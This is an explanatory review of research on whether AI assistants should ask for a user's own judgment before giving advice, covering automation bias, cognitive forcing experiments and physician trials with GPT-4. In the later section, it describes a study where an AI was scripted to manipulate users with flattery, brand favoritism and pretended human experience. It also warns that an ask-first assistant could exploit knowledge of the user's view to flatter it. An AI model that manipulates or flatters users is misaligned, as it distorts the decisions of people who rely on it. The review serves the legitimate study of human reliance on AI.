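# Should AI assistants ask for the user's own judgment before giving their answer?

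## The question, and why the first answer seen carries so much weight

AI assistants such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini usually answer a question as soon as someone asks it. This is the answer-first design. In the ask-first design, the assistant asks what the person thinks and waits for a reply before giving its own answer. The hope is that people will judge advice better if they have already thought the question through. Researchers in medicine, education, psychology and human-computer interaction have tested versions of this idea, often with systems other than chatbots, and their results do not all agree.

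Suppose a woman of 64 is about to retire. Her pension plan will pay her either $300,000 at once or $1,600 a month for life, and she can choose only once. She asks an assistant which to take. An answer-first assistant recommends the monthly payments, because they will add up to more than the lump sum after about fifteen and a half years and will protect her if she lives to 95. An ask-first assistant says it will give its view in a moment, but first asks which way she is leaning and her main reason. She leans towards the lump sum, because nobody in her family has lived past 75 and she still owes money on her house. The assistant then gives its recommendation, and she can compare it with her own judgment.

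The arithmetic in the answer-first reply is correct if you ignore interest and inflation ($300,000 divided by $1,600 is 187.5 months). But it leaves out her family history and her mortgage, and she may never mention them once she has read a confident recommendation. Asking for her view first brings them out, and takes her only a minute of typing. The risk is that the assistant then knows which answer she would like to hear, and may build her reasons into its reply (content steering) or agree with her whether or not she is right (sycophancy).

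Now suppose a parent writes that a two-year-old has just swallowed a button battery. The assistant's first line should tell the parent that the child needs emergency care now. Asking for the parent's own view first would be dangerous, because replying would take time and nothing the parent could add would improve that advice.

"High-stakes" therefore has a narrower meaning here than in everyday speech. It covers decisions that would have serious consequences if wrong, are hard to reverse, and can wait a minute. The pension choice meets all three conditions. The swallowed battery is extremely serious but too urgent to qualify.

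### What counts as asking first

Assistants already do several things that resemble ask-first, and it is easy to mistake evidence about one for evidence about another. A clarifying question asks for missing facts or aims, such as whether she is married and whether the pension would keep paying her husband after her death. She could answer a dozen of these without forming a view about which option to take. A refusal ("please see a financial adviser") withholds the answer permanently, while an ask-first assistant only delays it. Warnings that AI can make mistakes and explanations of the assistant's reasoning usually appear beside the answer, so she reads both already knowing the recommendation.

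A design is ask-first if the person commits to a judgment before seeing the assistant's. The assistant can ask for facts and a judgment in the same message, such as the person's age and which way they are leaning. But an experiment in which the assistant only collects more facts doesn't test an ask-first design, even if the conversations look similar.

### Relying too much and too little

The main error that asking first might prevent is overreliance, which means following the AI's advice when it is wrong. *Measuring and Mitigating Overreliance to Build Human-Compatible AI* (Ibrahim, Collins and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes overreliance, which is a behavior, from trust, which is a state of mind. Someone who distrusts an assistant but is short of time can still overrely on it. One of the paper's examples is a court brief in which lawyers unknowingly cited six judgments that a language model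 had made up.

Underreliance, the opposite error, is rejecting the AI's advice when it is right and one's own view is wrong. *Augmentation or erosion?* (Sánchez, 2026) reviews a trial with 50 physicians that probably shows it. Physicians who could consult GPT-4, by now an old model, while working through difficult written cases reached a median score of 76%. Those with only conventional resources reached 74%, and GPT-4 on its own reached 92%, so the physicians missed much of what the model could offer. They may have clung to their first diagnosis or prompted the model badly; the trial did not measure which. If they did cling to their first diagnosis, asking users for their judgment first could encourage underreliance, because people may hold on to an answer they have just written down.

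A fair test has to count both overreliance and underreliance, because a person who ignored all advice would never overrely on it but would miss good advice. These errors are harder to count for the pension decision than for an X-ray. Ibrahim and colleagues point out that life choices have no agreed benchmark of correctness, which makes overreliance harder to detect. This is one reason so much of the evidence comes from tasks with a known right answer.

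Two biases help explain why people rely too much on AI assistants. Anchoring is the influence of the first answer seen or given on later judgments. Automation bias is the tendency to accept automated output and discount evidence against it. Anchoring depends on which answer comes first, whoever it comes from, while automation bias depends on the answer coming from a machine. An assistant that answers before asking for the user's judgment exposes the user to both.

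It is uncertain how much the effect depends on the advice coming from a machine. Sánchez describes an experiment that gave physicians the same incorrect advice and attributed it either to an AI system or to a human expert. Their diagnostic accuracy fell by a similar amount either way, so the problem may lie in how people take advice generally. But a machine's output can change what people perceive even when it contains no information. In *Cognitive Bias Affects Perception and Decision-Making in Simulated Facial Recognition Searches*, participants compared an unknown culprit's face with those of three candidates. They saw more resemblance in whichever candidate the software had supposedly scored as more similar, although the experimenters had assigned the scores at random. All the candidates were innocent, yet 74% of participants identified one of them as the culprit.

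### The mammogram experiment

The best-known measurement of automation bias in medical imaging comes from *Automation Bias in Mammography* (Dratsch, Chen and colleagues, 2023). In the study, 27 radiologists read 50 mammograms and assigned each one a BI-RADS category, the standard grading of breast images that helps doctors decide what to do next. Beside each image they saw a category supposedly suggested by an AI system, but the researchers had simulated these suggestions so that they could control which ones were wrong.

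The suggestions for the first 10 mammograms were all correct, which gave the radiologists reason to trust the product. The researchers then planted 12 wrong suggestions among the next 40. The table shows how often the radiologists gave the correct category. Diagnostic Imaging's *What a New Study Reveals About AI, Bias and Mammography Assessment* gives the group sizes and the radiologists' average experience with mammograms.

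| Readers | Average experience | Correct when the suggestion was right | Correct when the suggestion was wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced (11) | 5 months | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced (11) | 13 months | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced (5) | nearly 11 years | 82.3% | 45.5% |

When the AI's suggestions were correct, the three groups performed almost equally well, so a hospital that checked only those cases would have concluded that five months of practice was enough. When the suggestions were wrong, the groups differed more, but even readers with a decade of mammography experience got fewer than half of the cases right. Dratsch expected the novices to be swayed, but told RSNA in *AI Bias May Impair Radiologist Accuracy on Mammogram* (2023) that the effect on highly experienced readers was a surprise. According to Diagnostic Imaging, the inexperienced readers rated the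 AI's accuracy at a median of nine out of ten and their own skill at a median of two. Deferring to the AI is reasonable for someone who holds those beliefs, but it fails when the AI is wrong because the reader cannot tell which cases those are.

The radiologists never read the images without suggestions, so the table compares one set of mammograms with another, and nobody knows how many of the 12 they would have misread unaided. Sánchez adds that 12 errors in 40 is far above the error rate of systems in clinical use, and that no patient's treatment depended on the readings. The experiment is good evidence that wrong advice misleads radiologists at every level of experience, but poor evidence of how often this happens in a hospital.

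A later study, *Automation bias in action* (Taib, Partridge and colleagues, 2026), includes the missing baseline. Ten readers from the English breast screening programme, with a median of 14 years' experience, read 60 cases unaided, then read the same cases six weeks later with a real commercial AI tool. The researchers deliberately included 14 cancers that the tool missed. The readers caught a median of 71% of these cancers unaided and 39% with the tool. Memory of the first round should, if anything, have helped them in the second.

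In the same study, however, readers did better with the tool than without it on 14 healthy cases that it had wrongly marked as suspicious, correctly clearing 39% against 21%. AuntMinnie's *Incorrect AI suggestions influence reader performance on mammography* shows one such image. Six of the ten readers marked something suspicious on it when working alone, but only two did so with the tool, whose marks there carried low suspicion scores. Readers can check a visible mark and dismiss it, but they have nothing to check when a mark is missing. An eye-tracker recorded slightly fewer fixations per second on the cancers that the tool had missed. Something similar could happen to the woman with the pension, who can question the assistant's reasons far more easily than she can notice that it never mentioned her mortgage.

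A small study from Milan suggests that committing to a judgment before seeing an AI's answer may make little difference by itself. AuntMinnieEurope's *AI can mislead radiologists* describes how six breast radiologists read 200 examinations while the investigators secretly shifted 30% of an AI's recommendations by one category. When radiologists saw the altered recommendation before making their own decision, they followed it in 36.1% of cases. When they saw it after an initial reading, they abandoned a correct first impression for it in 33.9%. The two rates are not quite comparable, because the second leaves out readers who were wrong from the start. With only six readers, a modest benefit could also have gone undetected. Even so, the result counts against expecting a prior commitment alone to protect people.

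In the Milan study, heatmaps showing which part of the image had influenced the AI had a larger effect, cutting both rates to between 17% and 18%. This suggests that explanations help more than ordering does, but the heatmap session came last, when the readers were seeing the same examinations for the third time.

Much of the first answer's pull probably comes from how hard it is to check. Sánchez suggests that a mark on an image is easy to verify, since the reader need only look at the spot, whereas checking a full diagnosis takes much the same reasoning as reaching one independently. This remains a hypothesis, but it fits the conversational case well. To check "take the monthly payments" properly, the woman would have to work through the decision herself, which is the work she hoped to avoid by asking. The style of the reply does not help her either. Ibrahim and colleagues note that language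 models state fabrications in the same fluent and often confident language as facts.

### Origins in medicine and forensic science

Physicians were trying to protect first judgments well before chatbots existed. In *Cognitive forcing strategies in clinical decisionmaking* (2003), the emergency physician Pat Croskerry traced most diagnostic errors in emergency departments to errors in thinking, and proposed that clinicians learn to watch their own reasoning and interrupt it where it tends to go wrong. The term "cognitive forcing function" comes from this line of work and refers to a step built into a decision that interrupts quick acceptance and makes the person think.

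In *Cognitive debiasing 2*, Croskerry, Singhal and Mamede (2013) describe degrees of forcing, from removing concentrated potassium from hospital wards, so that nobody there can give it by mistake, to a gentle nudge. They also list "exposure control", which is very nearly ask-first. Some emergency physicians do not read the nurse's notes until they have assessed the patient, and a clinician can discourage patients and colleagues from passing on another doctor's diagnosis until the clinician has formed an impression. In 2013 the practice rested on good sense and habit, since Croskerry and colleagues knew of no published examples.

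Attempts to teach forcing strategies have had mixed results. *Review of the Basics of Cognitive Error in Emergency Medicine* cites a randomised trial in which mental health professionals trained in debiasing made fewer diagnostic errors on written cases, and a study in which training in cognitive forcing did not reduce medical students' errors. Clinicians also have to remember to use a taught strategy, usually when they are busy. A computer interface can insert the step every time, and in 2021 Zana Buçinca and colleagues tested this form of cognitive forcing with AI advice.

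Research on forensic examiners supports a similar idea. The cognitive neuroscientist Itiel Dror found that fingerprint experts matched a suspect's print to one from a crime scene more often after hearing that a witness had placed the suspect there (recounted in DiCiro and Sreenivasan, 2025, *A Forensic Science-Based Model for Identifying and Mitigating Forensic Mental Health Expert Biases*). In *Biased and Biasing*, Dror explains that the suspect's print, which the examiner needs for the comparison, can also drive the reading of the evidence, when the evidence ought to come first. Official investigators found that circular reasoning played a part when the FBI wrongly matched a print from the 2004 Madrid train bombings to Brandon Mayfield, an American lawyer.

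*Sequential Unmasking* (Krane, Ford and colleagues, 2008) proposed a remedy for DNA analysis, and *Context Management Toolbox* (Dror, Thompson and Meissner, 2015) developed it into linear sequential unmasking. The examiner studies the crime-scene trace on its own and states its distinctive features before seeing the suspect's sample. In the example from *Evaluating the validity of testimony*, a handwriting expert examines the questioned document before looking at the suspect's handwriting.

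Ask-first closely resembles sequential unmasking, but the two procedures withhold different kinds of information. A witness's story contains nothing about the ridges of a print, so a fingerprint examiner loses nothing by working without it. An assistant's answer about a pension may be better than anything its user could work out alone, and the user, unlike the examiner, seldom has expert training. According to *Cognitive and human factors in legal layperson decision making*, sequential unmasking also limits the changes that examiners may make once they have seen the suspect's sample, and they must document any they do make. The woman with the pension can drop her first view without giving a reason, although her message mentioning the mortgage stays on the screen above the assistant's answer.

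## Experiments that make people decide, wait or click before they see advice

The woman with the pension gains little from stating her view unless doing so changes how she uses the assistant's answer. In theory, she has to work out which way she leans and why before she sees a recommendation, so her judgment draws only on what she already knows and isn't anchored by the advice. When the recommendation arrives, she can tell at once whether it matches her view. A mismatch gives her a reason to look more closely that she would not have had if she had read the recommendation first and found it sensible. She can also check the advice against her own reasons. She leaned towards the lump sum because her relatives died young, so she can check whether the reply addresses that.

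A person's disagreement with an AI is informative even when the person is the weaker judge. If the person is right 60% of the time on questions with two possible answers, the AI is right 80% of the time, and their mistakes are unrelated, they will agree on 56% of the questions, and the shared answer will be right 86% of the time. On the other 44%, the AI will be right only 73% of the time. Someone who compares the two answers therefore knows which questions deserve another look. This works only if the person answered first, because people who have seen the AI's answer will agree with it more often, which makes their agreement weaker evidence that it is right.

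In the same data, when the person and the AI disagree, the AI is right more than twice as often. Disagreement should prompt people to reconsider the question, but those who treat it as a reason to keep their own answer will do worse than those who defer to the AI.

Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021), in *To Trust or to Think*, draw on dual-process theory, which divides thinking into a fast, automatic kind and a slow, effortful kind. They suggest that people seldom apply the slow kind to each recommendation. Instead, people form a general impression of how competent the AI is and follow or ignore it accordingly. An explanation may not disturb this habit, since people can take its mere presence as a sign of competence. A step that people must complete before going on should interrupt the habit.

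### How committing first can backfire

People who have committed to a view may also give it too much weight. Psychologists study this in judge-advisor experiments, in which one person (the judge) makes the final decision and another (the adviser) offers an opinion. *Cueing and Cognitive Conflict in Judge-Advisor Decision Making* (1995), by Janet Sniezek and Timothy Buckley, compared judges who chose an answer before hearing any advice with judges who heard the advice first. The two groups correspond to ask-first and answer-first assistants, except that the advisers were human.

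When the answer is a number, researchers can measure how far the judge moves:

weight of advice = (final answer − first answer) ÷ (advice − first answer)

A weight of 0 means the judge ignored the advice, and a weight of 1 means the judge adopted it. Suppose the woman expects to live to 75, the assistant estimates 85 from mortality tables, and she settles on 78. She has moved three years out of ten, so the weight is 0.3. Judges tend to give advice less weight than their own opinion, which Ilan Yaniv and Eli Kleinberger called egocentric discounting in *Advice Taking in Decision Making* (2000). One explanation is that people know the reasons behind their own answer but not those behind the adviser's.

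Discounting advice does little harm when the adviser is only as accurate as the judge, but a good deal of harm when the adviser is much better, as an AI model often is. Suppose the judge's first answer and the advice have independent errors, and neither is systematically too high or too low. If they are equally accurate, the best weight on the advice is 0.5, which removes half of the expected squared error in the judge's own answer. A weight of 0.3 still removes 42%. But if the adviser's typical error is half the size of the judge's, the best weight is 0.8, which removes 80% of the squared error, while a weight of 0.3 removes only 49%.

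In *Confirmation bias in AI-assisted decision-making*, Bashkirova and Krpan (2024) gave mental health professionals and psychology students written cases to assess, with recommendations from a mock AI system. Participants trusted and accepted the recommendations more when these matched their own initial diagnoses. Those who claimed more expertise were more sceptical of recommendations that differed from their own judgment.

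Some of this is reasonable, since agreement raised the chance that the AI was right from 80% to 86% in the two-answer example. But if the person's first judgment had been no better than a guess, agreement would have added nothing, and people with weak first views may find it just as reassuring. An assistant that asks first prompts users to form a view that its answer may then match, so it could leave some of them more confident in a wrong answer than if it had never asked.

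Unsolicited advice may also irritate people. Buçinca and colleagues cite evidence that it can provoke resistance, which psychologists call reactance, when it contradicts what a person already thinks. This was one of their reasons for testing a design that hides the AI's suggestion until the person requests it.

### The meal experiment

In the founding experiment on cognitive forcing with AI advice, Buçinca and colleagues showed people a photograph of a meal and asked them to reduce its carbohydrates while keeping a similar flavor. Participants chose an ingredient to remove and a replacement for it, each from a separate list of about ten. Every meal had one ingredient with far more carbohydrate than the others, so the first choice had a clear right answer. Someone choosing at random would find that ingredient about 10% of the time and get both choices right about 1% of the time.

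The simulated AI identified the main source of carbohydrate in 75% of the meals. In the other 25%, it overlooked that ingredient and suggested replacing the one with the next most carbohydrate, which was low in carbohydrate. Each suggestion came with a list of the ingredients the AI had recognized and four possible replacements, each with an estimated carbohydrate reduction and a flavor similarity score. An attentive person could catch a mistake by noticing, for example, that the rice on the plate was missing from the list.

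The plain designs showed this suggestion and explanation immediately, and one of them also noted the AI's confidence whenever it was unsure. Another design had no AI. The remaining three were cognitive forcing functions. In the "update" design, the only ask-first one, people made both choices alone, then saw the AI's suggestion and could change their answer. In the "wait" design, they first saw a message for 30 seconds that the AI was processing the image. In the "on demand" design, they saw the suggestion only if they clicked a button.

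The researchers recruited 260 people through Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website for small paid tasks, and analysed the results of 199. Most of the people they excluded had repeatedly chosen ingredients that weren't on the plate. Each participant answered two blocks of 13 questions, with a different design in each block. The first question in each block was for practice, and the AI was wrong on three of the other 12.

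| | No AI | Plain designs | Forcing designs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right ingredient removed, all meals | 42% | 56% | 57% |
| Right ingredient removed, AI wrong | 49% | 8% | 27% |
| AI's wrong ingredient accepted | – | 64% | 48% |
| Both choices right, all meals | 17% | 35% | 33% |
| Both choices right, AI wrong | 18% | 3% | 9% |

When the AI was wrong, people with the plain designs found the right ingredient 8% of the time, while people with no help found it in about half of the same meals. Forcing raised the 8% to 27%, which recovered less than half of what people lost by seeing the wrong suggestion. Forcing also cut overreliance on the choice of ingredient from 64% to 48%, a statistically significant drop.

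Across all the meals, however, forcing made no difference (57% against 56%). People in the forcing designs must therefore have done slightly worse when the AI was right, so whether forcing is worthwhile depends on how often the AI is wrong. Both groups did better than people working alone but worse than the AI, which would have scored 75% by itself.

The forcing designs did not differ significantly from one another, which limits what the experiment can show about asking first. The 27% is an average over people who decided first, people who waited and people who could click to see the advice. On average, only about 44 people used each design with an AI, and each saw three wrong suggestions in that design, so a real difference between deciding first and waiting half a minute could easily have gone undetected.

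People using the update design started exactly as the unaided group did, so about half of them should have picked the right ingredient before the wrong suggestion appeared. If they finished anywhere near the 27% average, many of them abandoned a correct answer. Similarly, radiologists in the Milan mammography study gave up about a third of their correct first readings after seeing an altered recommendation. Writing down an answer evidently doesn't stop people from giving it up too easily, so the concern about stubbornness in judge-advisor research covers only part of the problem.

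### Did people mind, and who benefited?

In the meal experiment, participants gave the forcing designs slightly lower ratings than the plain ones for trust and willingness to use, but neither difference was statistically significant. On five-point scales, average trust in the AI was 3.72 with forcing and 3.91 with the plain designs, and willingness to use the system frequently was 3.62 against 3.78. Participants rated the forcing systems as significantly more complex (2.95 against 2.64), but they found the task no harder with them (2.84 against 2.86). They found working without AI the most demanding and least appealing option. These ratings are milder than commentators often suggest when they cite the experiment as evidence that people dislike being made to think. Communications of the ACM's *Accepting AI's Suggestions Is Harder When You Think*, for example, reports on Buçinca's authority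 that participants disliked the interventions.

The evidence for a trade-off between liking a system and using it well is mainly correlational. Participants who gave higher ratings for trust and preference did worse on the meals where the AI was wrong. That may partly reflect differences between people, because someone who trusts an AI is more likely to follow its mistakes whatever the design. The correlation doesn't establish that an assistant has to annoy its users to protect them from its errors.

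Buçinca and colleagues also asked whether forcing helped some people more than others. They used a four-item questionnaire to measure need for cognition, the trait of enjoying effortful thinking, and divided the participants at the median. When the AI was wrong, forcing significantly raised the share of people who found the right ingredient in both groups, from 8% to 29% among high scorers and from 9% to 26% among low scorers. On the harder test of getting both choices right, high scorers improved from 2% to 11%, but low scorers improved only from 3% to 6%, an increase that could have been chance.

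The researchers concluded that forcing might widen the gap between people who like thinking and people who don't. This is a fair concern, but the evidence for it is thin. The researchers tested each half of the participants separately and found a significant result in only one, which does not show that the halves differ. On choosing the ingredient, the halves improved by 21 and 17 percentage points, a difference of only 4 points.

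With the plain designs, high scorers accepted the AI's wrong ingredient 77% of the time, compared with 50% for low scorers, who more often made a different mistake of their own (38% against 16%). Forcing reduced overreliance significantly among high scorers, to 57%, but the drop among low scorers, to 37%, was not significant. Forcing also lowered high scorers' trust from 3.89 to 3.56 and their preference from 3.75 to 3.44, while low scorers' ratings barely changed. Buçinca and colleagues suggest that stricter forcing might therefore be more acceptable to low scorers, who currently gain less from it.

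Later work on need for cognition is inconsistent. Cau (2025) found no significant difference in accuracy between people high and low in the trait who used AI help to judge loan applications. A designer could not safely use a personality questionnaire to decide which users an assistant should ask for their own judgment first. The stakes and the setting may be better guides. A researcher interviewed by Communications of the ACM expects professionals in medicine or law to tolerate friction more readily than consumers, who usually abandon systems that demand effort.

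### Delay, request and partial answers

Making people wait or click is a weaker intervention than asking for their judgment first, because neither requires them to commit to an answer. The wait design is meant to give people 30 seconds to form a hypothesis, which they can then test against the AI's explanation, but they may spend the time thinking about something else. Fischer and Schraffenberger, in *How to Measure Cognitive Engagement in Machine-Assisted Decision-Making?*, point out that researchers have no simple way to measure whether people using decision support are mentally engaged. In most of these experiments, the only sign of thinking is a better answer. An ask-first assistant at least receives a written view, although a user in a hurry can type "not sure" and move on.

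A button has a different weakness, which is that people choose when to press it. *Passing the Buck to AI* (2025) describes an experiment in which 810 people sorted statements about food into facts and myths and could choose whether to see ChatGPT's decision and explanation. People with different decision-making habits used ChatGPT differently. An assistant that answers only on request may therefore be least helpful to people who habitually pass decisions to others, since they can press the button straight away.

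Other designs show people part of the answer. *Offline Reinforcement Learning for Adaptive Support in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* describes one that gives the AI's explanation without its recommendation, so people have to draw the conclusion themselves. For the pension, the assistant would explain how long the monthly payments take to overtake the lump sum, and how debt and life expectancy affect the choice, without naming an option. The woman would still have to decide, but with better information than if the assistant had only asked which way she was leaning.

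In *Cognitive Forcing for Better Decision-Making* (2025), Sander de Jong and colleagues tested partial explanations, in which the AI shows some of its solution and leaves the person to complete the rest. One study had 264 participants and the other had 210. According to the summary by Poonsiriwong, Lertsutthiwong and colleagues in *AI Watchdog* (2026), people followed wrong answers less often with a partial solution than with no explanation, and least often with a complete solution. The result fits better with the simpler idea that people catch mistakes when they can see enough of the working. If the effort of filling in the gaps protected them, the partial solution should have worked best.

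An assistant can also change the form of its advice. *Mitigating the impact of biased artificial intelligence in emergency decision-making* reports an experiment in which 438 clinicians and 516 non-experts read about mental health crises and chose whether to send medical help or the police. Without AI advice, their decisions showed no racial or religious bias. When a biased system recommended an action, both groups chose the police more often in emergencies involving African-American or Muslim men. When the same kind of system only flagged a feature of the case, without recommending an action, the participants' decisions stayed unbiased.

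That outcome is encouraging for anyone who wants to preserve people's own judgment, but the researchers achieved it by removing the recommendation that people would otherwise have followed, not by asking for a judgment first. This approach suits people who decide well by themselves, as these participants did. It would be less useful to someone who has no idea how to weigh a lump sum against a lifetime income and wants a recommendation.

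### Later tests, and several null results

Shrika Vejandla and colleagues tested cognitive forcing in psychiatry in *Impacts of Cognitive Forcing and Need for Cognition* (2026). According to Poonsiriwong and colleagues, 373 people made decisions about psychiatric patients' risk of violence, and none of three forcing interventions reduced the bias that the AI's recommendations introduced. The interventions failed most clearly among people low in need for cognition. Forcing might be expected to help in mental health emergencies, since people's unaided decisions there can be better than their decisions after biased advice. *Out with AI, in with the psychiatrist*, an earlier paper on decision support in depression care, had suggested forcing strategies for psychiatry and noted that nobody had explored how they would affect decisions in that field.

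This is the most direct challenge to the meal experiment, because both tested forcing against faulty AI advice. The difference in tasks may explain the results. Someone who looks again at a plate can see the rice that the AI missed, but rereading a description of an agitated patient won't plainly settle whether the patient is dangerous, and a biased recommendation can seem as plausible as it did the first time. If this speculative explanation is right, forcing would help most when a second look can reveal the answer. The pension decision would fall between the two, because the woman can check the arithmetic but can't check how long she will live.

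Ghosh, Sarkar and colleagues (2026) extended forcing to the longer, more open-ended tasks that people now give to language models. Their 214 participants reviewed AI-written plans and drafts for five pieces of work, such as an analysis of product reviews and a tidied set of council minutes. Three of the plans contained a planted error, such as a missing step. After a first look, one group chose a step of the plan and identified an assumption behind it. Another group picked the most critical step and considered what would happen if it changed or failed. A third group did both, and a control group only clicked "Proceed". Everyone then wrote feedback on the AI's work, and the researchers checked whether participants had caught the error.

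These questions come after the AI's output, so they test whether making people think about an answer helps once they have seen it, not whether asking first helps. The group that looked for assumptions accepted faulty work least often, and the group that imagined a step failing accepted it most often. Those two groups differed significantly from each other, but neither they nor the group that did both differed significantly from the people who just clicked "Proceed". This suggests that the choice of question matters, and that a badly chosen question may be no better than asking nothing.

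A second analysis, which adjusted for differences between participants and tasks, is hard to interpret because it contradicts the raw results. Ghosh and colleagues report that people who looked for assumptions had less than half the control group's odds of giving accurate feedback, which is the opposite of the raw result. The analysis also has people doing better on the tasks with planted errors, although the raw rates show them doing worse. Both contradictions would disappear if the model had been predicting inaccurate feedback. Looking for assumptions would then have beaten the control, which would be considerably more favorable to forcing. Until the researchers clarify this, the raw comparison is the safer guide.

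People's opinions were a poor guide to which exercise worked. Participants rated the combination of both exercises most helpful, although it did not significantly reduce overreliance. Of the twelve people interviewed in a separate part of the study, six preferred looking for assumptions and four preferred imagining a failure. One of them found that the second exercise interrupted their thinking. Designers who ask users whether an assistant's questions felt useful would learn little about whether those questions reduce overreliance.

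Poonsiriwong and colleagues ran the test closest to an ordinary chatbot. They built a browser tool that monitors a conversation with an AI and uses an animated dog to warn the user about manipulation. They had 150 people plan a trip and research a work presentation with an AI that was scripted to manipulate them, with tactics including flattery, favoritism towards certain brands and pretended human experience. A control group had no protection. The others either learned about these tactics beforehand or received warnings when the AI used them. In both of these groups, some participants only had to read the messages and others had to type a response.

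In the control group, people followed 71.7% of the manipulative recommendations. Warnings that appeared at the right moment and required no reply reduced this to 53.7%. When people had to type a reply to the same warnings, they followed 63.0%, which was not significantly different from the control group or the group that only read the warnings. Neither version that required a reply produced a significant reduction. With about 30 people in each group, the study cannot rule out a modest benefit from replying or show that it did harm, but the results don't support adding this step.

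Four in five participants never flagged a manipulative message, even in the groups that the tool had warned. Sycophancy was the hardest tactic to notice and among the most effective, with participants flagging it only 4% of the time and complying 77% of the time. This is a concern for asking for the user's judgment first, because an assistant that knows the user's opinion has more opportunity to flatter it.

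Repeated interruptions may cause problems too. *Who Does What?*, a paper on the roles that people give to language models in decisions, cites work suggesting that forcing can sometimes make automation bias worse, and mentions the "alert fatigue" of physicians who see too many warnings. The experiments on meals and writing plans lasted between 15 minutes and an hour, but a person who uses an assistant every day might respond thoughtfully to its question the first few times and then learn to type whatever makes the answer appear.

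### Is it worth checking?

A rival account treats overreliance as a choice about effort. Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues (2022), in *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making*, argue that people weigh the work of checking an AI's answer against what they stand to gain. In simplified form, checking is worthwhile when

chance that the AI is wrong × cost of missing the error > effort of checking

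On this view, someone who accepts a bad recommendation may have made a reasonable choice that turned out badly. In experiments, explanations have often helped less than expected because reading them took about as much work as solving the problem, so they did little to make the advice easier to check.

Vasconcelos and colleagues tested this with mazes. Participants had to find which of four exits a maze led to, with suggestions from a simulated AI that was right 80% of the time. In some conditions the AI also highlighted its route. When the AI was wrong, the route passed through a wall, so anyone who followed the line carefully could see the mistake. The mazes came in three sizes, from 10 by 10 squares to 50 by 50.

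In the first study, with 340 people, highlighting had no detectable effect on overreliance in the small and medium mazes. In the largest mazes, which were tedious to solve by hand, it reduced overreliance and improved accuracy. This advantage disappeared when the researchers described the same route in words ("left, up, right"), because following written directions through a big maze is almost as much work as solving it. The researchers then made the error obvious by coloring the path blue after it crossed a wall. Nobody in that condition followed a wrong suggestion, but it included only 15 people.

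In a study with 114 people, participants also followed fewer wrong suggestions when a correct answer earned them 50 cents instead of one cent. People making serious decisions should therefore be more willing to check advice than someone paid a few dollars to look at pictures of food, and experiments with small rewards may exaggerate how much people overrely on advice in those decisions. But higher stakes may not protect people much, since wrong suggestions misled even the professionals who read mammograms in the first experiments on automation bias.

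The mazes also gave people an unusual advantage, since every wrong explanation contained a visible error. A language model's reasons for a bad recommendation can all be true and still leave out what matters. Vasconcelos and colleagues chose mazes partly because they need no special knowledge, but most questions that people bring to an assistant do.

If overreliance comes from a habit of quick thinking, an assistant should interrupt the habit, but if it comes from the effort of checking, the assistant should make checking easier by showing the calculation or pointing to the fact on which the recommendation depends. The effort account fits several of the results better, including the findings that complete solutions worked better than partial ones and that heatmaps helped in the Milan study. It fits the meal experiment less well, because the AI's explanation was identical in the plain and forcing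 designs and people still caught more errors with forcing. Vasconcelos and colleagues explain this result by treating forcing as another change in effort, since it makes people spend the effort they would have saved by accepting the suggestion.

That reading suggests that asking first is useful because, once people have worked out an answer, comparing it with the assistant's takes little extra effort. But the comparison is only as good as the work behind their own answer. In the maze experiments, people who saw only the AI's suggestion overrelied on it more as the mazes got harder. If a question is as hard for the user as the harder mazes, asking for a first judgment may produce only a guess, which is a poor check on the assistant's answer.

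What the assistant does after the user answers also matters. *Explainable AI is Dead, Long Live Explainable AI!* (2023) objects that existing forcing designs still revolve around the machine's recommendation, because they explain only the option the machine chose. If the woman says she prefers the lump sum and the assistant responds only with the case for monthly payments, she doesn't learn how strong her own option is. The paper proposes building support around the hypotheses the decision-maker is considering. In her case, the assistant would explain how her family history and mortgage favor the lump sum and how a long life would count against it.

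Giving a first answer might help users most with catching omissions, the errors that AI explanations expose least. A user who has just typed that she still owes money on her house can easily notice if the reply ignores the debt. None of these experiments tested whether people catch omissions more often after writing down their reasons, but this possible benefit may be the best argument for asking for reasons as well as a choice.

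## Trials of who answers first when the adviser is a language model

Most of the experiments described so far used simulated advice, such as a wrong grade planted beside a mammogram. Advice from a language model comes with paragraphs of reasons, can respond to what the person has already written, and is often more accurate than the person's own answer. Any of these differences could change the effect of asking for the person's judgment first. Few trials have randomly assigned people to answer before or after seeing a language model's work, and the results depend heavily on whether the model was right and how much time people had.

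### Seventy physicians and GPT-4

*From tool to teammate in a randomized controlled trial* (Everett, Bunning and colleagues, 2026) reports the most detailed medical trial. Seventy US physicians, nearly all in internal medicine, spent an hour working through up to six written cases based on real patients. For each case they listed three possible diagnoses with the findings for and against each, chose a final diagnosis and proposed up to three next steps. Two physicians graded each answer out of 19 points without knowing which group it came from.

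The AI was GPT-4 with standing instructions to act as a diagnostic partner. In the AI-first group, which corresponds to the answer-first design, 27 physicians pasted the case into the system and could read its analysis before answering. In the clinician-first group, which corresponds to the ask-first design, 43 physicians answered by themselves, using Google or medical references if they wished. They then gave the system the case and their answers, read its analysis, and either revised or kept their answers.

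| | AI first | Clinician first | Conventional resources only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Physicians | 27 | 43 | the same 43, before using the AI |
| Completed cases | 108 | 146 | 146 |
| Average score | 85% | 82% | 75% |
| Average time per case | 631 seconds | 688 seconds | – |

Both groups that used the AI scored significantly higher than physicians with conventional resources. The AI-first group scored 3 points higher than the clinician-first group. This difference was not significant, but Everett and colleagues designed the trial to detect a gap of 10 points, so it could easily have missed a smaller real one. The 95% confidence interval ran from about 2 points in favor of clinician-first to almost 8 points in favor of AI-first. For physicians like these using an AI this accurate, answering first is therefore unlikely to raise scores much, and it could quite possibly lower them moderately.

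The AI-first group did 8.9% better on the final diagnosis and next steps, the part of the score that matters most to a patient. This was a significant difference, but these items together carry only 4 of the 19 points, so it amounts to about a third of a point per case. The groups did not differ in how well they listed evidence for and against each diagnosis.

The result on final diagnoses and next steps is less certain than it looks. It was one of several secondary outcomes, and the t-test behind it apparently treated cases as independent, although each physician contributed three or four. The researchers also randomized whole sessions of up to five people instead of individuals, which left the groups uneven. More than half of the AI-first physicians came from one Boston hospital, compared with about a third of the others. Everett and colleagues call the trial exploratory, and this finding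 in particular needs to be replicated.

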